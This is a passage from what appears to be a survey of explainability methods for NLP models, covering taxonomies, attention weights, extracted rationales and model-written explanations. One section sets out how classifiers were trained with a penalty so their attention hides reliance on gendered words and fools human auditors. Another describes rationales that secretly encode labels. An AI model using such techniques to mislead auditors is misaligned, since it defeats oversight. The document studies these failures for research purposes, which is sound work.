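The second category is the most useful addition. Suppose the film-review classifier writes a sentence to justify each label. The sentence for the comedy phrase explains that label, but researchers would still need a post-hoc method to find out how the classifier treats reviews in general. The classifier is self-explaining locally but a black box globally, and a single category on the timing axis can't describe both.

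Leiter and colleagues also note that post-hoc methods work on models in the first two categories. "Self-explaining" and "post-hoc" are therefore not strict alternatives. A researcher could run LIME on a classifier that already writes its own explanations, and compare LIME's explanations with the classifier's.

A neural module network falls somewhere between their first two categories because it has a readable program made of opaque steps. The second category also doesn't indicate whether the explanations are faithful. Luo and colleagues' term "in-built" may suggest that a model is transparent merely because it produces an explanation, but the second category avoids this suggestion.

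Leiter and colleagues also mention explanations that cover a group of inputs, such as all the texts that a classifier wrongly assigns to one label. These are neither local nor global. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's 2021 survey placed only one method in this middle scope. Leiter and colleagues cite two studies of this kind, which slightly strengthens the case for it.

### Models built so that faithfulness can be measured

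Two years later, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) challenged the timing axis itself. It describes intrinsic and post-hoc explanation as rival schools of thought. Supporters of the intrinsic approach believe that people can explain only models designed to be explainable. Supporters of the post-hoc approach believe that people can explain any model, though with difficulty, and that unconstrained models are more widely useful.

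Madsen and colleagues think both schools have mostly failed. Designers of intrinsic models usually constrain only part of the network and leave the rest opaque, as in neural module networks. In post-hoc research, groups have repeatedly proposed methods that others then discredited. Without any guarantee of faithfulness, researchers wouldn't be able to recognise a faithful method.

This criticism is fair for large neural networks but too sweeping for simpler models. Madsen and colleagues themselves accept linear regression as a reasonable choice for someone who needs an interpretable model, as long as they still measure the faithfulness of the explanations.

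They describe three alternatives, all of which use ordinary neural networks but change what developers train them to do:

- Developers can train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. This may go wrong if a second network produces the explanation. That network can learn to work out the label itself and pass it on in code, for instance by highlighting a comma in every positive review.
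- Developers can train a model so that it is easy to measure how faithful an explanation is.
- Developers can train a model to give both an answer and an explanation, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues call these "self-explaining models", a narrower use of the term than in most surveys. They knew of no way to make such explanations faithful.

The second alternative is the most fully developed. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies it to models that learn language by filling in hidden words. The starting point is the usual deletion test, in which hiding important words should do more damage than hiding random ones. These models typically learn from texts with 12% or 15% of the words hidden, whereas the test may hide any share up to 100%. The procedure is roughly as follows:

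1. Train the classifier on texts with words hidden as well as on complete ones, so that it learns to handle any combination of missing words.
2. Use a statistical test to check that incomplete texts are not unfamiliar to it.
3. Hide the words that an explanation ranks highest, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from hiding random words.

Hase and colleagues had used similar training to handle unfamiliar inputs. Madsen and colleagues also suggest that once faithfulness can be scored, a computer could search for the explanation with the best score. For the comedy phrase, it would try many rankings of the words and keep the one whose top words, if removed, would most affect the classifier's prediction.

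Such a model has no obvious place on the timing axis. The search happens after training, so the explanation is post-hoc in the usual sense, but developers must have prepared the model for it. Madsen and colleagues describe the change as a move from inherently explainable models to inherently measurable ones. That seems an improvement, because anyone can check a measurement, whereas models have often been called inherently explainable without being shown to be so.

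If the computer chooses an explanation for its high score, the score is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is good. Lyu and colleagues cite a mildly reassuring result from Zhou and Shah, who searched for explanations with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency and found that these also did reasonably well on several other measures. The approach is also limited to explanations that rank parts of the input, and it can't help an outsider explain a finished model that wasn't trained this way.

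### Adding the mechanism that an explanation covers

Calderon and Reichart added a fourth axis to the usual three, the mechanism that the explanation describes. It has four main values:

- Input-output explanations relate the text to the model's answer, as LIME does.
- Concept-output explanations relate an idea in the text to the answer. They might show how the score for a review changes if the reviewer praises the acting.
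- Input-internal explanations describe what the hidden states represent, and include probes.
- Internal-internal explanations describe what a component such as a neuron or an attention head does inside the network.

The new axis is needed because the old ones can't separate probing from mechanistic interpretability. Calderon and Reichart classify both as global, post-hoc and model-specific.

They also changed the meaning of the timing axis by defining an intrinsic explanation as one that appears during the prediction and that the model relies on. The second condition brings the definition closer to faithfulness because it excludes explanations the model never used. However, they then class all natural-language explanations as intrinsic, including those a model writes after giving its answer. The answer can't have relied on text that did not yet exist. Lyu and colleagues made almost the same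 mistake with predict-then-explain models.

Calderon and Reichart consider causal evidence essential for faithfulness, but they left it out of their main table because it varies among methods in the same family. Lyu and colleagues had declined to rank their families for the same reason. Calderon and Reichart found causal methods in only 5.2% of the NLP papers and 1.9% of those from other fields.

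They focused mainly on the people who use explanations, and the old axes were informative about them. In healthcare, where patients and doctors care about individual decisions, 66.5% of the papers used local explanations. In neuroscience, where researchers compare language models with the brain, 75% used global ones. The choice between local and global explanations seems to match a real difference in what people need, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested in 2017.

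### Large language models and the old axes

Scope and timing are harder to apply to language models that write long answers. Among 2023 and 2024 papers from outside NLP, Calderon and Reichart found explanations in ordinary language in 48.7% of those that used large language models and 6.2% of those that did not. These explanations are easy to get because a user can ask the model for one.

Surveys disagree on whether a model's own written justifications are intrinsic or post-hoc. Calderon and Reichart call them intrinsic, while *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) lists prompting a model for a justification as a post-hoc method. Both labels are understandable, because the same model produces the answer and the justification but may write the justification only after the answer is complete.

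Scope is also difficult because a chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a single paragraph involves many predictions, whereas a classifier makes only one about the comedy phrase. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) discusses what it means to explain the next word in "My grandmother is a". A user might reasonably want to know why the model continues with "loving", but there may be nothing worth explaining when the next word is a "the" or an "a".

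The model also chooses among likely words partly at random. On another run it might have written "strict", and there would be a different word to explain. Amara and colleagues suggest explaining the probabilities of all the likely words instead of only the one that appeared. Yet they introduce the field with the usual distinctions between local and global and between self-explaining and post-hoc. "Local" could refer to one word, the probabilities behind it, or a whole answer, so a survey has to specify which.

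*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term "local" to whole outputs. Its local category contains feature attribution, natural-language explanations, retrieval-augmented generation (where the system looks up documents before answering) and chain-of-thought reasoning (where the model writes out steps before answering). But it formally defines a local explanation as a simpler function built to account for the model's output on one input, with a penalty for complexity. This definition describes LIME well but doesn't fit a chain of thought, which is a piece of text and not a simplified copy of the model.

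### New divisions after 2023

Zhao and colleagues' survey of explainability for large language models instead divides methods first by how people adapt a model to a task. According to the summary in *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), the survey uses the local-global distinction for models that developers fine-tune, or train further for a particular task. For models that users direct with prompts, the topics include why a model invents facts, how uncertain it is and what fine-tuning contributed. The division makes sense, because it is much easier to explain how a film-review classifier works in general than to do the same for a chatbot with thousands of uses.

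*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the architecture of the model. Its three classes are encoder-only models, which build representations of a text, decoder-only models, which generate text, and encoder-decoder models, which do both. This may help someone who already has a model and wants to know which methods to try. It is weaker as a classification of explanations, because gradients are available in all three architectures, so the same gradient-based method would have to appear three times. Ferrando and colleagues also start from the model, but *DeformAr* (2025) describes their taxonomy as based on components, such as neurons, layers and attention heads. That suits researchers who study a network's internals but leaves little room for methods that don't use them.

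The old division by timing, between post-hoc and intrinsic methods, remains common, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to judge faithfulness. The survey favors intrinsic methods because, it argues, post-hoc ones rely on approximations of the model instead of its own computation. One reason it gives is that attribution methods depend on local surrogate models. This is true of LIME but not of gradients, which come directly from the network's own weights. Gradients can still mislead users, but for different reasons. The survey partly exempts experiments that alter a model's internal components from this criticism, but it warns that their detailed results are hard to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

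Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, keeps both the scope and timing axes but notes that researchers have no universal taxonomy. He also groups methods as attention-based, gradient-based, feature attribution and example-based. These groups overlap, because gradient methods are a form of feature attribution, and Lyu and colleagues complained about the same fault.

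Kancharla compared three methods on DistilBERT, a small language model he had trained to classify film reviews. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while a method based on attention often highlighted punctuation and a marker that the model adds to every text. He rated integrated gradients more faithful. But he judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction. He did not test this by deleting words or by using a model whose basis for its predictions he already knew. The classifier might have depended on the punctuation, and his comparison could not have detected this.

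## Do attention weights and extracted rationales explain the model that produces them?

Attention weights and extracted rationales only partly explain the models that produce them. Both belong to the local self-explaining class, the largest in Danilevsky and colleagues' survey. Attention weights show exactly how a network combined its hidden states, but a hidden state doesn't represent only one word, and very different weights often give the same prediction. An extracted rationale shows which words one part of a system used to predict the label, but not why another part selected those words.

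### What an attention weight multiplies

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe a typical attention classifier of the time. An encoder turns the T words of a text into hidden states, h₁ to h_T. The attention layer gives each state a positive weight, α₁ to α_T, and the weights add up to 1. The classifier uses them to average the states, then converts the result into a probability:

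h_α = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

p = σ(θ · h_α)

Here θ is a list of learned numbers, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Multiplied out, the number inside σ is the sum of α_t × (θ · h_t) over all positions. Each position therefore contributes its attention weight times a score for its hidden state. With invented numbers, the comedy phrase might work out as follows:

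| Position | Attention weight | Score of the hidden state | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "best" | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| "unpredictable" | 0.2 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| All other words | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 2.3, and σ(2.3) is 0.91. A heat map of the attention weights would shade "best" darkest, although "unpredictable" contributes more.

Another problem is that attention weights apply to hidden states, not directly to words. The encoder is often a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the state at "best" can contain information from every other word. If the encoder spread the favourable signal so evenly that every state scored 2.3, any set of weights would give 0.91, even one that put all the attention on "the".

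### Do different weights give different predictions?

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this on classifiers that used a recurrent encoder, with tasks that included film reviews, news articles and hospital notes.

Neither expectation held consistently. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1. The correlation on the film reviews rose to about 0.65 when the encoder processed each word separately, which suggests that much of the mismatch arises because hidden states mix information from different words.

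Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's weights 100 times. The output often barely changed, even where one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the classifier gave a 0.01 probability of "positive" both times. But when a hospital note showed that the patient had diabetes, moving the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such notes are enough to establish the diagnosis.

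The correlations are the weaker part of this evidence, because gradients are not the true measure of importance either, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. They also note that many irrelevant words in a text could add noise and lower the correlation. But noise alone would not explain why gradient scores generally agreed much better than attention did with the effects of deleting single words.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They checked only whether attention weights correctly rank the hidden states, not the words, by their effect on the output. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the last layer. Removing the highest-weighted state usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in classifiers that apply attention to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted label for 84% to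 90% of the texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith next removed states in order of attention, from the highest weight down, until the label changed, and compared this with removing them in order of the gradient for each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance, which seems a fair reading of their results.

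### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The trained network would never have produced those weights, so they are not a real alternative account of what it did. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

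They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by replacing the learned weights with equal ones and retraining. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets from the later tests.

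Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original classifier's predictions while making their attention weights as different from the original's as possible. This test is stricter because one set of parameters has to produce the misleading weights for every text. The training still succeeded, and on IMDB one network had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with substantially different weights. The differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, so the earlier experiment had exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

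Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence for attention comes from a third experiment. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately, and made it use weights taken from elsewhere. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent classifier | 0.753 | 0.905 |
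| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original classifier's weights helped most, so they are not arbitrary and tend to pick out words that are informative about the label. This does not show that the classifier relied on those words, since a text may contain several informative words and a network may use only some of them. The last row supports Jain and Wallace's concern, because a network can make nearly the same predictions as the original with weights that are poor at identifying informative words.

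The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should worry anyone who hopes to find the one faithful explanation in attention. They defend using attention for plausible explanations, a use that Jain and Wallace had not tested.

### Hiding a reliance on gendered words

The networks with misleading weights also raise a practical question, which is whether a developer could use attention to deceive an auditor. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that this is easy. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the training loss:

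penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the share of attention on the forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a is 0 and grows without limit as a approaches 1. It does not discourage the network from using the forbidden words.

In the clearest experiment, classifiers labeled biographies as male or female, and the correct label depended only on the pronouns. An ordinary recurrent classifier put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns and was always right. When trained with the penalty, it put almost no attention on them and was still always right. It must still have relied on the pronouns, because a classifier trained without them reached only 63.3% accuracy.

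Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that information from the pronouns still reached the output. In the recurrent classifier, the hidden states of neighbouring words already contained this information, so accuracy stayed above 99% even when the researchers set the pronouns' attention to exactly zero after training. A simpler classifier, which had no encoder to move information between positions, fell to about 50% accuracy in the same test. It had instead learned much larger embeddings for the pronouns, so they affected the output even with tiny attention weights.

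They also asked people to judge classifiers that distinguished surgeons from other physicians. The researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the classifiers to use gender. The penalty reduced attention to gendered words from 50.3% to 0.08% without lowering accuracy from 96.4%. Three graduate students looked at 50 highlighted biographies for each classifier. They suspected that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary classifier's predictions but none of the manipulated classifier's. They also rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

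Three participants is a very small sample, but the evidence of deception doesn't depend on them, because the weights no longer highlight the gendered words. The method failed on one task, where the smaller classifiers lost accuracy as their attention moved. It also requires deliberate manipulation, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading weights. But an auditor who sees only the weights can't tell which kind of training produced them.

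### Is attention self-explaining?

The surveys' disagreement over attention depended on whether the explanation is the weights themselves or a researcher's later reading of them. The weights can reasonably be called self-explaining because they are the exact values the attention layer used to average the hidden states.

Reading attention weights as measures of word importance is a separate, post-hoc step. It means treating each hidden state as if it represented only the word at its position, and ignoring how large the state is and what the last layer does with it.

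Transformers also require a choice of which attention heads to examine or how to combine them. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it computes 144 sets of weights for every text. In Pruthi and colleagues' unmanipulated BERT classifier that distinguishes surgeons from physicians, gendered words received 13.9% of the attention on average across heads, but 99.7% in the head that gave them the most. These two figures would give an auditor opposite impressions of how much the classifier relies on gendered words.

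*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want a faithful score for each word should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients, instead of attention. This seemed sensible for the classifiers of the time, but newer evidence is less favourable to gradients. *ICE* (2026) tests attention and gradient scores on seven language models and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method, the scores did worse than chance in deletion tests. Most of these failures involved gradients, which had given the highest scores to function words at the start of sentences.

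Attention was also inconsistent. Its success rate (50% is chance) was 44% for GPT-2 on film reviews but 86% for Llama 3.2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Deletion tests have their own faults, so these figures don't settle which method is better, but they suggest that conclusions from 2019 may not hold for current models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the original debate was largely about encoder models that classify text, not models that generate it.

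### A selector and a predictor

Extracted rationales are meant to avoid the leak through hidden states by physically removing the other words. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the system that most later ones follow. It consists of two neural networks, a selector and a predictor (they called them the generator and the encoder), and works as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection.
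2. The system uses these probabilities to draw a binary mask z, with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops.
3. The predictor receives only the words marked 1 and predicts the label or rating from them.

Nobody tells the system which words are the right ones. Its training data contains only texts and ratings, and the selector learns from a cost:

cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between 0 and 1)

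The second term favours short rationales, and the third favours consecutive words. For the comedy phrase, the mask 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 keeps "best and most unpredictable", four words with two switches. The mask 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 keeps "best" and "unpredictable", two words with four switches. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the two rationales incur the same penalty, so the choice depends on which one gives the better prediction.

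Training is difficult because a mask contains only zeros and ones, so the selector can't improve it by small adjustments. It also can't try every mask. The comedy phrase has 2⁷ = 128 possible masks, but a beer review in Lei and colleagues' data averages 145 words and has more than 10⁴³. They therefore sampled a few masks for each text and computed the loss for each. Every update lowers a sampled mask's probability in proportion to its loss, so on balance masks with lower loss become more likely.

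Lei and colleagues tested the system on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. People had marked the sentences about each aspect. Of the words the system selected to predict the appearance rating, 96% came from the sentences marked for appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model that selected about as many words. The system achieved this impressive result without any marked examples in training, but the result measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

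### A guarantee about the predictor

The argument that extracted rationales are faithful does not depend on these results. The predictor receives only the selected words, so no other word can influence its prediction, whereas attention offers no comparable guarantee. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) calls such rationales faithful by construction, however complicated the predictor is.

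However, the guarantee covers the predictor and not the whole system. The selector has read every word, and it can pass on what it has learned through its choice of words. Consider two invented reviews, each with one comma and one full stop:

- "The year's best, most unpredictable comedy." (positive)
- "Handsome, but an unfulfilling suspense drama." (negative)

Suppose the selector keeps only the full stop when a review is positive and only the comma when it is negative. The predictor can then learn that a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative", and it will be right whenever the selector has classified the review correctly. For a positive review, the full stop is a faithful explanation in the required sense, since the predictor saw only that, but it doesn't show why the system considered the review positive.

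The loss function does not discourage this. A punctuation mark counts as one word, so the rationale "." incurs no greater length penalty than "best". Its total loss may even be lower, because "best" sometimes appears in negative reviews, whereas the code is as reliable as the selector that produces it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this kind of rationale a Trojan explanation. To see whether real systems might produce them, they trained a separate network to predict a system's output from the mask alone, without the words. For Lei and colleagues' system on IMDB reviews, the network was right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, they predicted the same system's output from little more than counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the rationale. These predictions were right 58% of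 the time, compared with 51% for the same counts from the full reviews.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictor used such signals. Some of them may occur even in sensible rationales. If favourable reviews tend to state their verdict early, for example, the position of a sensible rationale will correlate with the label. But the results do show that the rationales carry information in forms that a reader wouldn't notice.

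Actual failures look much like the invented one. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a positive beer review from which a system like Lei and colleagues' selected only a full stop, though they say they picked the example for effect. The failure was more regular in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), where the system selects whole sentences and, in most cases, eventually selected the first sentence for one label and any other sentence for the other.

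A rationale can also mislead while looking sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that says "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector might classify the review as negative because of "Iran", then send the predictor the word "disappointed", which it will also treat as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the system's answer, although "Iran" is not in the rationale. A reader would notice a problem if the rationale were a lone full stop, but would have no reason to doubt "disappointed".

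### Training the parts separately

Lei and colleagues' selector and predictor can develop a code because they train together and each adapts to the other. Joint training is also unstable. Sun and colleagues name the difficulty of training both parts from the final labels alone as a drawback of the approach. Jain and colleagues' method, called FRESH, separates the training into three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on complete texts and use it to score the importance of each word, for instance by attention or gradients.
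2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the consecutive passage with the highest total score, and discard the rest.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the words that remain.

FRESH's importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the guarantee applies to the new one. Even if attention explains the first classifier poorly, FRESH can still use it to select useful words for the new one.

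Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with Lei and colleagues' method, using BERT-type networks for both. The F1 scores below are for the better of the versions they tried:

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
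| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH came close to the full-text classifier except on single sentences, where keeping 20% of the words leaves only three or four. Its scores also varied much less with the random starting point. On those sentences, FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82, while Lei and colleagues' method ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

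FRESH's advantage was smaller when people, rather than a model, did the final classification. Given only the passages FRESH selected from long film reviews, they identified the correct label 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length. On this dataset, the test is therefore weak evidence of how well FRESH selects passages.

Separate training removes the feedback between the two parts, but the choice of words may still encode the label. The first classifier has read the whole text and learned to predict the label, so its importance scores can depend on its answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, the mask alone predicted FRESH's output on IMDB 54% of the time, much closer to chance than the 69% for Lei and colleagues' system. On medical trials, the figures were 39% for FRESH and 33% for Lei and colleagues' system, which is chance level. Jacovi and Goldberg think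 a selector is safe only if it has no access to the task, and they knew of no system that met this condition.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee leaves the selection unexplained. FRESH addresses unstable training well but only partly solves the problem of hidden codes.

### Other repairs

Researchers have also tried to discourage codes while keeping joint training. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes several attempts, including 3PLAYER, which adds a second predictor that sees only the words the selector left out. If that predictor can still identify the label, the rationale must have missed something. In the example above, the second predictor would find "best" and "unfulfilling" among the leftover words, and the selector would have to choose different words.

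Such measures don't always work, and Liu and colleagues investigated why. They trained a predictor on fragments making up a random 10% of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on similar fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The predictor also did badly on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised accidental patterns. In ordinary joint training, when a predictor relies on accidental patterns, the selector learns to keep supplying them.

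To address this, Liu and colleagues add a third network, the attacker, which searches each review for fragments that make the predictor give the wrong label. In the punctuation example, it would select the comma from a positive review, and the predictor would output "negative". Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50:50 output for that comma, so the comma no longer signals a label. They report better results than recent competing methods on six text datasets. However, the attacker can remove only the patterns it finds, and it would not necessarily flag "disappointed", which is real evidence for a negative label.

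Jacovi and Goldberg instead have the predictor classify the full text first. The selector then searches for a set of words that leads the same predictor to the same answer, and the system checks that it does. Because the decision has already been made, the selector can't influence it, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But the selected words are presented only as supporting evidence, since other words may also have played a part. Almost any survey would classify this explanation as post-hoc, but anyone can check whether the selected words produce the same answer. For this purpose, it seems more trustworthy than an explanation produced together with the decision.

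### Marked words and excluded words

Attention heat maps and extracted rationales both highlight words, so they can look the same. Attention weights depend on the encoder that produced the hidden states, and rationales depend on the selector that chose the words, but the highlighting explains neither network. The two methods differ in how unhighlighted words can affect the output. A pronoun with no attention can still affect it through its neighbours' hidden states, whereas a word that the selector drops can influence it only through its effect on the selection.

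That restriction comes from the system's design, not the form of the explanation. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) examines GPT-4 and Gemini when they are prompted for a label and supporting quotations from the text. The quotations look like Lei and colleagues' rationales and are easy to check against the text. But the model processes the whole text before it quotes anything. Even if the prompt requests the quotations first, the model can still use the rest of the text when it generates the label.

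## Is an explanation that the model writes part of its reasoning?

A written explanation is part of a model's reasoning only if the model's answer depends on it. Many explanations don't meet this condition because the model writes them after choosing the answer. Others influence the answer but are incomplete, because they leave out something else that also influenced it.

### Before, after or together

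Suppose the film-review classifier labels the comedy phrase "positive" and also writes "the reviewer ranks this comedy above every other film of the year". The label and the sentence could depend on each other in three ways:

| Arrangement | Causal order | Can the sentence affect the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | Review → label → sentence | No |
| Explain, then predict | Review → sentence → label | Yes |
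| Both at once | Review → shared hidden states → label and sentence | No, but the same hidden states may shape both |

If the classifier predicts the label before writing its explanation, the explanation may still be accurate, because the network may retain some information about how it chose the label. But this order doesn't guarantee accuracy, and the label would be the same even if the explanation were nonsense.

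If the model writes its explanation first and the component that chooses the label sees only that explanation, the label is guaranteed to be based on the explanation alone, as with an extracted rationale. The explanation still doesn't show how the system came to write it. If the component can also read the review, there is no such guarantee, because it may ignore the explanation.

When a network produces a label and an explanation together, neither causes the other. The explanation could be faithful if it draws on the hidden states that determine the label, but a large network can also learn to do the two tasks separately.

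Most surveys would call all three arrangements self-explaining, because the system supplies its own explanation. But the explanation can influence the answer only if the system writes it before the answer.

### Systems that explain first

The contrast between the first two arrangements goes back to *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which added human-written explanations to SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labeled "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it contradicts the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither. In one pair, the premise describes an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands.

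Camburu and colleagues trained two kinds of system on this data. PredictAndExplain chooses a label and passes it to a component that writes the explanation. ExplainThenPredict writes the explanation first, and a separately trained network chooses the label from the explanation alone. The researchers graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, counting only pairs with a correct label:

| System | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
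|---|---|---|
| PredictAndExplain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| ExplainThenPredict, without attention | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| ExplainThenPredict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

They concluded that explaining first slightly reduced accuracy but gave more reason to trust that correct labels had the right basis. The comparison slightly favours ExplainThenPredict, because they tuned it for explanation quality but tuned PredictAndExplain only for label accuracy. The grades also measure only whether an explanation is correct, not whether the system used it.

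CAGE, which the surveys classify inconsistently, applies the idea to multiple-choice questions about common sense. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) calls the version that explains first "reasoning" and the version that answers first "rationalization". In the reasoning version, a BERT classifier reads the generated explanation along with the question and the possible answers. Adding the explanations raised accuracy on the development questions from 63.8% to 72.6%, so the explanations clearly influenced some answers. But the classifier could still read the question, so we can't tell from the gain which answers depended on the explanation.

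In another test, Rajani and colleagues gave the classifier explanations written by people, and accuracy rose to 89.8%. They considered this test unfair because the people had seen the correct answers. Of the human explanations, 58% contained the correct answer, so an explanation can help a classifier simply by revealing the answer.

### When the wording reveals the label

Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argued in *NILE* that an explain-then-predict system may be predicting first. The component that writes the explanation must first infer the correct label, and the form of its sentence can then reveal that label. People who wrote explanations for SNLI often used "X implies Y" for entailment and "Just because X doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, so a network that reads the explanation needs only to recognise the pattern. In the e-SNLI results, a network could identify the label from the explanation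 alone in 96.8% of cases, which supports this concern.

The problem resembles the punctuation code in extracted rationales, where the selector decides and the predictor merely decodes. NILE tries to avoid it by writing an explanation for every possible label:

1. Three language models, each trained on explanations of one label, write an argument for entailment, an argument for contradiction and an argument for neutrality.
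2. Another network reads each argument together with the sentence pair and gives it a score.
3. The label whose argument scores highest becomes the answer, and that argument becomes the explanation.

Because every pair comes with all three arguments, their patterns no longer reveal the correct label. However, the scoring network could still use the pattern to see which label an argument supports, then judge the sentence pair for itself and ignore what the argument says. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar trained one version with additional examples in which it had to score the proper argument above random arguments for the same label. They then tested both versions by changing or removing parts of the input:

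| Input to the scoring network | Accuracy without the additional training | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pair and its own arguments | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pair and arguments taken from other pairs | 88.1% | 35.3% |
| Sentence pair only | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| Arguments only | 69.4% | 46.1% |

Without the additional training, the network did almost as well when given arguments about unrelated sentences, so it made little use of their content. The usual deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, would have missed this. Both versions fell to chance when the arguments were removed, and the version without the additional training did better when given only the arguments, so it would have looked at least as faithful as the other.

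The additional training targeted the same kind of substitution as the test, which partly explains the good result. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the network may have learned other shortcuts. The advantage of their method is that anyone can replace an explanation and see whether the answer changes, which is impossible when the system writes its explanation after its answer.

### Labels and explanations from one network

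Separate networks have another disadvantage. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) pointed out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a natural explanation rarely makes sense without the question. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. On a version of the dataset with five possible answers, a network that saw the question, the answers and a human explanation was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.6% without the question.

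Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore studied single networks that produce both a label and an explanation, which had become the most common design for free-text explanations. They fine-tuned T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, and tested for two relationships between its labels and explanations that must hold if the explanations are faithful.

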